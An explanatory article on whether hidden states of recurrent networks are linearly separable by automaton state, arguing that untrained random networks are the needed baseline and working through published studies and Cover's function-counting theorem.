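# Random and untrained recurrent networks as baselines for claims that hidden states are linearly separable

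## What does it mean for hidden states to be linearly separable?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the bits of a string, one element at a time and updates an internal vector, called its hidden state, after each element. Anything the network retains about earlier elements must be in that vector. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned therefore collect its hidden states, label each one, and check whether hyperplanes (lines in two dimensions, planes in three, and so on) can divide the vectors by label without a mistake. If they can, the labelled states are linearly separable.

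Hidden states can be linearly separable even in an untrained network with random weights. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, where they keep the random weights fixed and train only a linear classifier on the hidden states. Separability is often taken as evidence that training has given the network a representation of whatever the labels stand for, but by itself it doesn't show how much of the result came from training and how much from the number of dimensions, the architecture, the input and the choice of labels.

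### The update and the readout

The simplest recurrent network, the Elman network, computes its hidden state by the rule

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

The vector $x_t$ encodes the input at step $t$. For a small alphabet, it usually has one coordinate per symbol, with a 1 for the current symbol and 0 elsewhere. The hidden state $h_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per hidden unit, so the states lie in an $n$-dimensional space. The starting state $h_0$ is commonly all zeros. The $n \times n$ matrix $W$ contains the recurrent weights, which act on the previous hidden state. The matrix $U$ contains the input weights, and $b$ is a vector of constants called the bias. The function tanh maps each coordinate separately to a value between −1 and 1. The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every step. An output layer turns $h_t$ into a prediction, and training adjusts all of these weights to reduce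 prediction error.

Gated networks, mainly the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), compute extra factors between 0 and 1 at each step. These factors control how much of the old state is kept and how much new content is added. The LSTM also has a second vector, the cell state, in addition to the hidden state, while the GRU blends old and new content in a single vector.

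A linear readout, which interpretability work calls a linear probe, is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher fits to hidden states the network has already produced. For two classes, it has a weight vector $v$ and a constant $c$, and it classifies a hidden state $h$ by the sign of $v \cdot h + c$. The boundary, where the sum is zero, is a hyperplane. For several classes, the readout has a vector $v_k$ and a constant $c_k$ for each class $k$, and it picks the class with the largest score $v_k \cdot h + c_k$. The boundary between any two classes is again flat, so each class's region has flat sides. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, call this piecewise linear separability. They fit their readouts by logistic regression and by linear discriminant analysis, two standard methods for choosing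 the vectors and constants.

### Labels from a finite automaton

Human annotators can label the words of a sentence with parts of speech. For strings from a formal language, a finite automaton provides cleaner labels. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. Some states are designated as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes reading it in one of them. A common small example tracks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It has two states, even and odd, and starts in even. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

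The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats hidden states as the counterpart of automaton states, because in both machines the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. However, a recurrent network may have infinitely many states. To label hidden states, Muškardin and colleagues run the network and the automaton on the same string and record both states after every symbol. In their experiments, 2,000 strings yield roughly 10,000 different hidden states per network.

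The procedure is easy to follow with a single hidden unit. Take $W = 0.5$, $U = 1$, $b = 0$, feed in the symbols as the plain numbers 0 and 1, and let the network read the string 1011:

| Step | Symbol read | Hidden state | Label (automaton state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | odd |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | odd |
| 3 | 1 | 0.83 | even |
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | odd |

In order of size, the hidden states are labeled even, odd, odd, even, odd. With one unit, a hyperplane is a single threshold, and no threshold separates the even states from the odd ones, so these five states are not linearly separable by parity.

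Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, call a map from hidden states to automaton states a decoding function. Its decoding accuracy is the share of steps, averaged over strings, at which the decoded state matches the true one. They also define a stricter score, transitional accuracy, which compares the decoded next hidden state with the state the automaton reaches in one step from the decoded current state. A decoding function can do well on the first score without preserving transitions, because a readout is fitted to hidden states one at a time, without using the automaton's transition rule.

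### Separable, accurate on new sequences, clustered

Three different statements often appear together in this literature. One is that the sampled states are separable, meaning that some readout correctly classifies every hidden state in the finite set collected. Muškardin and colleagues limit their claim to this set, writing that an error of zero implies separability on the sample.

Held-out accuracy is a readout's accuracy on sequences not used to fit it. The data has to be split by sequence because two strings with the same opening symbols produce identical hidden states until they differ. Shuffling individual hidden states into fitting and test sets will therefore put copies of the same vector in both.

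The strongest claim is that the hidden states form tight clusters, with those for one automaton state close together and far from the rest. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) make a claim of this kind in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*. They added a little noise to the activation function during training, and the units saturated, meaning that their activations stayed near the extremes of their range. The hidden states then formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton, and when they perturbed a state at random, the network returned to the original clusters.

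Linearly separable classes need not form separate clusters. For example, a network with two hidden units might produce eight states, four labelled even and four labelled odd. The even states lie at (−0.9, 0.1), (−0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1), and the odd states lie at the same first coordinates with a second coordinate of −0.1. The horizontal line through zero separates the classes perfectly, but each state is closer to its counterpart in the other class (0.2 away) than to its nearest neighbour in its own (0.6 away). k-means, which does not use the labels, groups points to minimise the total squared distance to the cluster centres. With two clusters, it splits these states into a left half and a right half, for a total of 0.80, compared with 3.60 for the split by label. Each half contains two even and two odd states, so the clusters carry no information about parity.

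Classes are linearly separable if each forms one compact cluster, well away from the others. Assigning each state to the nearest cluster centre $m_k$ is then always right, and that rule is a linear readout with scores $m_k \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}|m_k|^2$. Compact clusters don't guarantee linear separability when a class occupies several of them. For example, if four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square and diagonally opposite corners share a label, no line separates the two classes. The difference between linear separability and clustering matters in practice. Of the 1,350 trained networks that Muškardin and colleagues examined, logistic regression separated the automaton states without error in 1,235, while k-means with one cluster per automaton state matched them perfectly in 49.

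The three properties can also appear at different times during training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network of 100 units on the parity task, using all strings up to length 10, and counted its distinct hidden states as training went on. At first the network fitted the training strings with a complete tree, in which every string had its own hidden state. As the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge, and the network came to answer correctly on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. Even then it kept far more than two hidden states, because many strings that the automaton treats alike never came to share one. When there was too little data or the initial weights were too large, this merging never happened, and the network fitted the training strings but stayed at chance on strings of length 100.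 The classifier here is the network's own output layer, not a readout fitted afterwards, but the distinction between fitting and generalising is the same.

### The readout is trained too

Fitting a readout is a form of learning, and its success depends on several things besides what the network has learned. The most obvious is the choice of labels. If we relabel the five hidden states in the table by whether the last symbol was a 1, a threshold of 0.6 separates them. The same threshold works for strings of any length, because the hidden state is at least 0.76 after a 1 and at most 0.47 after a 0. The readout therefore has perfect held-out accuracy, even though the network's weights are untrained round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

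How easily hidden states can be linearly separated depends on the number of points relative to the dimension. A two-class linear readout on $n$ hidden units has $n + 1$ parameters, and it can usually fit any labelling of $n + 1$ or fewer points, even a meaningless one.

How well a readout can score also depends on the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a readout's score has no fixed meaning without two reference points: a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best the full input could predict. Its test case used transformers, which are not recurrent, trained to pool the results of simulated studies. On data from a shifted distribution, the readouts' $R^2$ (the share of variance they explain) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The readouts covered slightly more of the distance from floor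 to ceiling, 82% compared with 78% before the shift, so the drop in $R^2$ alone does not show that the representation got worse.

### The untrained network as a comparison

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, with its weights as first drawn at random. The researcher passes the same sequences through it, attaches the same labels, and fits a fresh readout by the same method. The fresh fit is essential, because a readout tuned to the trained network's coordinates would fail on any other network and the comparison would flatter training. If $A$ stands for the score of a readout, the quantity of interest is

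$$A_{\text{trained}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} A_{\text{untrained},\,i},$$

where the average runs over $B$ separate random draws, since one draw may be lucky. Dimension, architecture, input, labels and sample size are equal on both sides. What remains is meant to be the effect of moving the weights from their initial values to their trained ones.

Random networks are a much harder baseline to beat than chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), readouts for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, a pretrained transformer, but at no layer were they significantly better than readouts on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. With $B$ random copies, the p-value is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, plus one, divided by $B + 1$, so 100 copies allow a p-value no lower than about 0.01. For parts of speech,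 the middle layers did score above the random copies. The paper sensibly cautions that a small gain over random copies does not mean that the trained layers lack the information, because much of it was already present in the vectors for individual words and survived a pass through random layers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that random weights still carry out a basic computation, which may preserve or amplify structure in the input. The result also depends on how the weights are drawn, so a study that uses an untrained network has to specify how it drew them.

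A trained network's advantage over an untrained one can depend heavily on how much labelled data the readout is trained on. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs to study how training affects hidden states, using nonlinear readouts with a hidden layer. On part-of-speech tagging, with readouts trained on all the labelled data, the first layer of the untrained network came within about 3 percentage points of their best kind of trained model, a bidirectional language model. With readouts trained on 1% of the labelled data, the gap between the same networks was about 20 points.

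## What has been found in trained recurrent networks?

Interest in the geometry of hidden states began with attempts to recover an automaton from a trained network. In 1996 Omlin and Giles, among the first to do this, described the basic procedure, which is to cluster the hidden states, treat each cluster as an automaton state, and record which cluster the network moves to on each symbol. Others replaced their clustering method with k-means or with methods that look for dense regions. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had more success with an algorithm that learns the automaton by querying the network, as Michalenko and colleagues recount. As early as 1993, Kolen warned that cutting a continuous space into cells loses information, and Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found that the clusters became unstable on longer strings. Muškardin and colleagues call the assumption behind these methods the clustering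 hypothesis. They tested it on a large scale, first asking whether the hidden states are linearly separable at all.

### Automaton states in 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues used 59 regular languages, which are languages that a finite automaton can recognise. Five came from earlier work, including three of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages over two symbols. They generated the rest at random, using 30 automata that only accept or reject, with 5 or 10 states, and 24 Moore machines, which emit an output symbol in every state, with 8 or 12 states. For each language they trained Elman networks with tanh, Elman networks with ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero), LSTMs and GRUs. They trained each type in three sizes, twice per size, which gave 24 networks per language and 1,416 in all. They kept the 1,350 that correctly classified at least 80%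 of a separate sample of strings.

The size of a network depended on its language. If the automaton had $t$ transitions (pairs of a state and an input symbol), the network had one layer of $t$ units, one layer of $1.5t$, or two layers of $t$. A single layer of $t$ units is enough for an Elman network to encode the automaton exactly, and no automaton had more than 72 transitions. A one-layer Elman or GRU network therefore had at most 108 hidden units, against roughly 10,000 distinct hidden states in the sample. By Cover's count of separable dichotomies, that is far too few dimensions for a linear readout to fit arbitrary labels. (For LSTMs the researchers joined the cell state to the hidden state, which doubles the dimension but doesn't change the picture.)

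Logistic regression separated the classes without error in 1,235 networks, or 91% of the total. Linear discriminant analysis did so in 1,003, or 74%. It can miss a separating hyperplane that exists, because it places its boundaries using the mean of each class and a spread shared by all classes. Both figures are lower bounds on the number of separable networks.

The researchers fitted both classifiers to the labelled hidden states and scored them on the same states. They describe no train-test split, so the figures measure separability on a sample, not held-out accuracy. Overfitting probably explains little of the result, because there were many vectors per dimension. But the 2,000 strings that supplied the hidden states were also used to decide when to stop training. Each network trained until it classified all of them correctly for three epochs (passes through the training data) in a row.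 The researchers never tested the classifiers on strings that had not been used to produce the network.

Part of the separability follows from the networks' accuracy alone. The output layer is a linear classifier on the hidden state, so if a network classifies every string correctly, a hyperplane divides the final hidden states into accepting and rejecting ones. For an automaton with one accepting and one rejecting state, this guarantees that a linear readout can identify the automaton's state from the final hidden state without error. The automata here had at least four states, so the readout also had to tell apart states with the same output, and accuracy alone doesn't explain that separation. Training may have produced it, because a network must keep such states distinct if they lead to different outputs later. The network may also have kept them distinct before training, because different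 strings had produced them.

### Ambiguity and the number of clusters

To put readouts and clusterings on one scale, Muškardin and colleagues define the ambiguity of a cluster $k$ as

$$\mathrm{amb}(k) = \frac{1}{\log |Q|}\sum_{q} p_q \log \frac{1}{p_q}.$$

Here $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states, $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's hidden states whose label is $q$, and the sum runs over the labels that occur in the cluster. The score is the entropy of those labels divided by $\log |Q|$, so it ranges from 0 (one label only) to 1 (all labels equally common). With a four-state automaton, a cluster that holds equal numbers of two labels scores 0.5. Weighted ambiguity is the average score over clusters, weighted by cluster size. For a readout, the hidden states assigned to each class form a cluster, and a weighted ambiguity of zero means that the readout made no errors.

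The table gives the number of networks in which each method reached zero. DBSCAN, OPTICS and mean shift are clustering methods that find dense regions. The bandwidth of mean shift sets the size of the neighborhood it uses around each point. The researchers ran OPTICS and mean shift on a quarter of the hidden states to save computing time.

| Method | Average number of clusters | Networks with zero weighted ambiguity (of 1,350) |
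|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 8 | 1,235 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (uses labels) | 8 | 1,003 |
| k-means, one cluster per automaton state | 8.5 | 49 |
| k-means, eight clusters per automaton state | 67 | 783 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 639 |
| OPTICS | 156 | 16 |
| Mean shift, a quarter of the default bandwidth | 136 | 1,296 |
| Mean shift, an eighth of the default bandwidth | 391 | 1,331 |

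Mean shift with the narrowest bandwidth outperformed logistic regression without using labels, because it hardly grouped the hidden states at all. In the most extreme network, it found 1,448 clusters among about 2,500 vectors, and a cluster with one member has zero ambiguity whatever its label. Muškardin and colleagues concede that this weakens their support for the clustering hypothesis. A sufficiently fine clustering would also reach zero ambiguity on an untrained network or with random labels.

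The k-means result with eight clusters per automaton state is better evidence of real grouping, because 58% of the networks still scored zero even though each cluster held about 150 hidden states on average. The worst network scored 0.67. These results suggest that a trained network typically spreads one automaton state over several clusters.

Linear separability also had outliers, the worst being a network with a weighted ambiguity of 0.935 under logistic regression. The main text gives the mean for logistic regression as 0.0004, and the appendix gives it as 0.004. The smaller figure can't be right, because the worst network alone adds about 0.0007 to the mean. GRU hidden states were the easiest to cluster, and by the paper's count both linear methods separated them without error in 88% of cases. ReLU networks had the highest ambiguity on average, even with logistic regression. The researchers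 suggest that this is because ReLU activations have no upper limit, whereas tanh units can settle near their extremes. That is a property of the activation function, so the ranking of architectures might be similar before training.

### The missing control

Neither the paper nor its appendix scores an untrained network. The instructions that Muškardin and colleagues published with their code list scripts for training the networks, clustering their hidden states and retraining networks with constructed weights, but none for untrained networks. Leaving out this baseline can hide the fact that a random network would score just as well. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses a simulation with feed-forward networks to compare random weights with weights trained to make two underlying variables linearly readable. At a width of 1,024 units, a linear readout recovered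 the variables from the random network as well as from the trained one, even though the trained network laid them out on a flat plane and the random network bent them into a saddle, along directions that the readout ignored. This simulation doesn't show what an untrained recurrent network with 108 units or fewer would score on automaton states.

Muškardin and colleagues varied the starting weights in one experiment. They constructed weights that make an Elman network imitate a given automaton, with one hidden unit per transition and every unit close to −1 or 1. They then added random noise to the weights and retrained the network. Among the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy, logistic regression separated the hidden states without error in 92. DBSCAN worked better with a smaller radius than it had on ordinary networks, which suggests that the hidden states lay closer together, and they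 conclude that initial conditions affect clustering. So some of a trained network's geometry can come from its starting weights. But these starting weights already encoded the automaton, and the paper shows the noisy networks before retraining only in a picture, without a score.

A plot of ambiguity during training is the closest thing to an untrained control. The clusters became less ambiguous as accuracy rose, with Spearman rank correlations of −0.87 for the Elman network, −0.96 for the LSTM and −0.90 for the GRU. Only the weights change within a training run, as in a comparison with an untrained network, so the plot is good evidence that training improved the clusters.

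This result leaves the question of linear separability open. The plot is about clusters, and hidden states can be linearly separable even when their clusters carry no information about the labels, so an untrained network might start with ambiguous clusters and a linear readout that makes no errors. A rank correlation also depends only on order, so a fall in ambiguity from 0.05 to 0 can give the same coefficient as a fall from 0.9 to 0. The text doesn't report the ambiguity at the initial weights.

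### Context-free languages

A year later, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) extended their study to languages that no finite automaton can recognise. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, they trained 600 networks on 15 context-free languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. A pushdown automaton can recognise such a language because it has a finite set of locations plus a stack, a memory that can grow without limit. All 600 networks classified more than 80% of strings correctly. However, logistic regression separated the hidden states without error in only 43 networks when the states were labelled by location alone, 30 when they were labelled by location and stack length, and 35 when they were labelled by location and the top symbol on the stack.

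Given these failures, a linear readout evidently can't fit every sensible labelling of about 10,000 hidden states, so the 91% on regular languages is not an artefact of a method that always succeeds. The failures also show that a network can do its task fairly well without making the textbook machine's states linearly separable. This study has no untrained control either, so we don't know whether an untrained network would have failed on the same labels.

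The 2024 study also compared accuracy with weighted ambiguity across networks and found a correlation of −0.802 for regular languages and −0.012 for context-free ones. Some of the first correlation is probably a training effect, but the comparison mixes languages of different difficulty. When an automaton is small and easy, a network may reach high accuracy and its states may also be easier to classify with a readout or clustering. Muškardin and colleagues also tested whether weighted ambiguity stays below 0.05 in at least 95% of networks trained on the regular languages. They couldn't establish this for the two linear methods because of outliers, and they report no statistically significant support for linear separability in general.

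### When the readout falls short

Michalenko and colleagues had reached a more qualified result in 2019. They generated about 500 regular languages from random regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), with minimal automata of up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half in the language and half not. They made the negative examples by swapping characters in valid strings or shuffling those strings, so that the examples wouldn't be too easy. They compared linear readouts (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) with nonlinear ones, including neural networks of several sizes.

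The nonlinear readouts did no better. Accuracy fell in much the same way for every readout as the number of automaton states grew, and the researchers describe it as not very high in general. Even a nonlinear readout with more parameters than it needed never reached zero error on its training data. If no readout can tell two automaton states apart, the network must have mapped some strings with different labels to nearly the same hidden state.

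This is hard to reconcile with the error-free readouts that Muškardin and colleagues found in most of their networks. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of training. Muškardin and colleagues trained each network on 50,000 strings, to perfect accuracy on the validation strings, while Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 strings and required only that accuracy pass a threshold. If training explains the difference, it affects separability considerably, at least for this type of label. But the studies also differ in their languages and network sizes, and neither varied the amount of data while keeping everything else fixed.

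Michalenko and colleagues explain the errors by abstraction, meaning that the network treats several automaton states as one. To find out which states, they tried merging each pair, kept the merger that raised the readout's accuracy the most, and repeated this until two states remained. In a language of simplified email addresses, the first states to merge included two in which the automaton is reading a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the procedure tended to merge states that stand for the same position in the string. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy on test data. After merging, the readout's next state also mostly agreed with the one the automaton would reach.

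Merging states makes any classification easier, and classification becomes trivially perfect when only one state is left. The researchers therefore compared their procedure with a baseline that merges states at random, and theirs gained accuracy faster. This rules out that any merging would have helped as much. But the baseline still uses the trained network, so it doesn't show whether the same mergers would have worked on an untrained one.

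Untrained networks might well have confused the same states, because a network whose hidden state depends mostly on the last few symbols would also confuse two automaton states that both come after a run of the same letters. The first few mergers were the same in networks with different numbers of hidden units, which Michalenko and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But all these networks received the same strings, so similarities in the input could explain the match as easily as a shared learned abstraction.

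### Studies since 2024

Much recent work on tracking automaton states concerns linear recurrent networks, which are closely related to state-space models and update the state by a linear map, without tanh. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) includes a proof that uses a linear decoder, but it also notes that a nonlinear decoder allows a smaller state for some regular languages, such as those that track a product of permutations. In practice, the decoder in these models usually contains a small neural network. Training can then succeed without making the states linearly separable, because the decoder can separate them after the recurrent step. The finding of Michalenko and colleagues that linear readouts suffice may therefore not apply to these models.

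*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) identifies one head, a unit within a layer that keeps its own recurrent state, as the part of the model that tracks state. It bases this on the distribution of a parameter recorded during a run, not on a readout. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) uses linear readouts on transformers that track a running product in a group (a set of elements with a rule for combining any two). The readouts predict which class of elements the product belongs to and its place within that class. The protocol is stricter than in the older work because it keeps whole sequences out of the fitting data and repeats the fit with labels shuffled within each sequence. All nine models in the comparison are trained.

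*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) comes closer to what is needed, although its labels are not automaton states. The method fits a separate linear readout at each sequence position and at selected training epochs, and reports accuracy separately for fitting and test data. This shows when in training a label becomes linearly readable, which the plot of cluster ambiguity could not. The epochs are numbered from 1, and adding the initial weights as epoch 0 would provide an untrained control.

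van Rossem and Saxe did look at the start of training. They extracted an automaton from their parity network at every epoch, and at first it had few states and random outputs, because the small initial weights gave different strings nearly the same hidden state. A linear readout might still have told those strings apart, since it can magnify small differences, but they fitted none. Their stronger evidence for learning concerns which hidden states merged later. Of the 103,460 pairs that did, every pair agreed on all possible future outputs. Mere closeness of the input strings would not explain such a perfect record.

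*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) uses an untrained network as a baseline for linear readouts of features of a simulated environment. The network is trained to predict the environment's next state, and an extra term in the training objective can reward it for making some features linearly readable. The experiment compared training without this term to training with the term at a weight of 64. For features the term did not cover, the network trained with it beat the untrained network, but the one trained only on prediction did not.

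## When does high dimension alone make labels separable?

With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can divide a set of points into any two groups, even arbitrary ones. If that explained why hidden states in trained networks are separable, their separability would not be evidence of learning. The function-counting theorem, associated with Thomas Cover's 1965 paper, establishes how many dimensions are enough.

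### Counting dichotomies

A dichotomy is one way of dividing a set of points into two classes, so $P$ points have $2^P$ dichotomies. Suppose the points lie in $N$ dimensions and are in general position, meaning that every subset of $N$ or fewer points is linearly independent. In the plane, for example, no two of them may lie on the same line through the origin. The number of dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can produce is then exactly

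$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $P-1$, and it is zero when $k$ exceeds $P-1$. As long as the points stay in general position, the count depends only on $P$ and $N$, so moving them can change which dichotomies are separable but not how many.

Steiner proved the underlying geometric theorem in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli later extended it to any number of dimensions, as Cover and Efron recount. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits Winder and several others with using the theorem to count linearly separable partitions.

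*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. When a new point is added to $P$ points, each of their $C(P,N)$ separable dichotomies gives rise to either one or two new ones. It gives rise to two if one of the hyperplanes that produce it passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt can put the point on either side. If none of them passes through the new point, it gives rise to only one, because they all have the point on the same side. If two of them had it on opposite sides, gradually turning one into the other would move the hyperplane across the point.

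The total for $P+1$ points is therefore $C(P,N)$ plus the number of dichotomies that a hyperplane through the new point can produce. Such a hyperplane contains the whole line from the origin through that point, so the positions of the other points along this line make no difference. Projecting the line away leaves $P$ points in $N-1$ dimensions, still in general position, and these have $C(P,N-1)$ separable dichotomies. Hence

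$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1).$$

A single point has two dichotomies in any space of at least one dimension and none in zero dimensions. The table below follows from these starting values and the recursion. Each remaining entry is the sum of the one above it and the one above and to the left.

| Points | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=4$ | All dichotomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
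| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, which is why binomial coefficients appear in the formula. Applying the recursion $P-1$ times reduces $C(P,N)$ to a sum of terms $\binom{P-1}{k}\,C(1,N-k)$, where $C(1,N-k)$ is 2 if $k$ is at most $N-1$ and 0 otherwise.

The readouts in this literature usually have an offset, the constant $c$ in $v \cdot h + c$, so their hyperplanes need not pass through the origin. An offset is equivalent to one extra dimension, because appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point turns $v \cdot h + c$ into the dot product of $(v, c)$ and $(h, 1)$, which has no offset. The number of separable labellings is then $C(P,N+1)$, and general position means that no $N+1$ of the original points share a hyperplane. For the four corners of a square, $C(4,3)$ is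 14 out of 16 labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same class and adjacent corners different classes.

### The numbers for fifty dimensions

The probability that a random labelling is separable is $C(P,N)/2^P$, the share of dichotomies that are separable. It equals the probability that $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $N-1$ heads. When $P = N$, there are only $N-1$ tosses, so the probability is 1. When $P = 2N$, there are $2N-1$ tosses, so exactly one of the two sides, heads or tails, comes up at most $N-1$ times. By symmetry, the probability that it is heads is exactly one half.

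| Points in 50 dimensions | Separable through the origin | Separable with an offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 58% |
| 125 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 200 | about 2 in 10 trillion | about 6 in 10 trillion |

For large $P$, Orhan's approximation of the share is $\Phi\big((2N-P)/\sqrt{P}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share therefore drops from nearly all to nearly none over a few multiples of $\sqrt{P}$ points, which is a small fraction of $P$. Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, also calculates that when randomly labelled points are added one by one, the set stays separable, on average, until it holds $2N$ points. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, takes this number as the natural capacity of a family of surfaces with $N$ degrees of freedom.

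Cover's argument also applies to curved separating surfaces, as long as the classifier is linear in its adjustable weights after computing any nonlinear features of the points. A readout that uses all squares and products of 50 hidden units, along with the units themselves and a constant, has 1,326 weights and a capacity of 2,652 points. When a nonlinear readout succeeds where a linear one fails, the reason may therefore be only that it can fit many more arbitrary labellings.

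### The loose version

Papers on random networks often cite a looser form of the theorem, that a nonlinear map into more dimensions makes data more likely to be linearly separable. *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?* (Coil and Cheney, 2025) cites three papers that explain the benefits of random layers this way. The looser form omits several conditions, each of which matters for hidden states.

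The theorem gives the share of all $2^P$ dichotomies that are separable, and nearly all $2^P$ are arbitrary labellings with no meaning. This share doesn't determine whether a particular labelling is separable. A million points in the plane are separable if the label is the sign of the first coordinate, but the four corners of a square are not separable if one diagonal pair is labelled positive and the other negative.

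Separability from high dimension alone also requires the points to be in general position, which extra dimensions don't guarantee. A linear map from the plane into a thousand dimensions leaves the points on a plane, so the same dichotomies are separable as before. Only a nonlinear map can make more of them separable.

Nonlinearity alone is not enough either. Mehlig makes the diagonal labelling separable without adding a dimension, by replacing the coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$ with $u_1 = (x_2 - x_1)^2$ and $u_2 = x_2$. If the corners of the square have coordinates 0 and 1, the map permutes them and puts the two diagonal classes on opposite sides of the line $u_1 = \tfrac12$. But four points in general position in the plane always have 14 separable dichotomies, so the map must also make a previously separable labelling inseparable. That labelling is the value of $x_1$. A nonlinear map into the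 same number of dimensions can make some labellings separable only by making others inseparable, so whether it helps depends on which labels a researcher cares about.

Separability on the fitted points does not imply anything about held-out accuracy. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps points out that if a separating hyperplane exists for any labeling, its existence is no reason to expect correct predictions for new objects.

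Cover's 1964 report calculates the probability that a new point is ambiguous, meaning that two hyperplanes that both separate the old points put it in different classes. As in the proof of the recursion, this happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. For readouts with an offset, the probability, averaged over all separable dichotomies, is therefore $C(P,N)/C(P,N+1)$. In 50 dimensions it is 1 for 50 points and 0.86 for 100. It is still about a third for 200 points, although random labels on that many points are almost never separable. Cover notes that his calculation ignores that points of the same class may bunch together and that fitting methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Both should make real readouts generalise better than the formula suggests.

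Finally, the theorem allows points to lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplane. A readout with such a small margin (the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point) would fail as soon as the hidden states moved slightly. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, use an earlier result by Gardner for the number $\alpha_0$ of random points per dimension that a hyperplane can separate with margin $\kappa$:

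$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)} = \int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\kappa - t)^2\,dt.$$

The formula holds for large $N$, and a margin of $\kappa = 1$ is roughly the distance of a typical random point from a random hyperplane. A margin of zero gives $\alpha_0 = 2$, which agrees with Cover. A margin of 1 reduces $\alpha_0$ to about 0.52, so the capacity in 50 dimensions falls from 100 points to about 26.

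### Ten thousand hidden states

Muškardin and colleagues collected roughly 10,000 distinct hidden states per network. Their largest possible networks, two-layer LSTMs with 72 units per layer, have 288 dimensions, counting the hidden and cell vectors of both layers. A linear classifier with an offset has a capacity of 578 points in that space, and the sample was about 17 times larger. The probability that a random two-class labelling of that many points is linearly separable in 288 dimensions is below $10^{-2400}$.

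Real hidden states may not be in general position, but *On the information in spike timing* (Marzi, Hespanha and Madhow, 2018) points out that this can only lower the number of separable dichotomies. The automata had about eight states on average instead of two, but high dimension alone is still not enough to make their labels separable. A linear readout for several classes has to separate every pair of classes, and with eight equally common labels each pair covers about 2,500 hidden states, which is more than four times the capacity.

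The figure of $2N$ describes typical dichotomies, which are fairly balanced, so very rare labels are an exception. Chung and colleagues note that when the smaller class contains only a small fraction $f$ of the points, the capacity for random points grows like $1/(f\,|\log f|)$. High dimension alone could therefore separate an automaton state that only a handful of strings reach, but not all eight states at once if most of them are common.

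Cover's ambiguity ratio is also somewhat relevant to the missing held-out test. With 10,000 points in the 108 dimensions of the largest one-layer Elman networks, only about 1% of new points would be ambiguous if the labels were typical of separable ones, so there would be little freedom left in placing the hyperplane. But an unambiguous point can still be misclassified, because the label that all the separating hyperplanes give it may differ from the automaton's.

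The number of dimensions therefore can't by itself explain the results of Muškardin and colleagues, but training isn't the only explanation left. An automaton's state and a network's hidden state are both functions of the string read so far, even if the network is untrained, so the labels are far from random.

### Counting clusters instead of points

Comparing 10,000 with $2N$ assumes that the hidden states are well spread out. If many strings lead to almost the same vector, a hyperplane that keeps a reasonable distance from the points must put them all on the same side. The number to compare with $2N$ is then closer to the number of such clusters than to 10,000.

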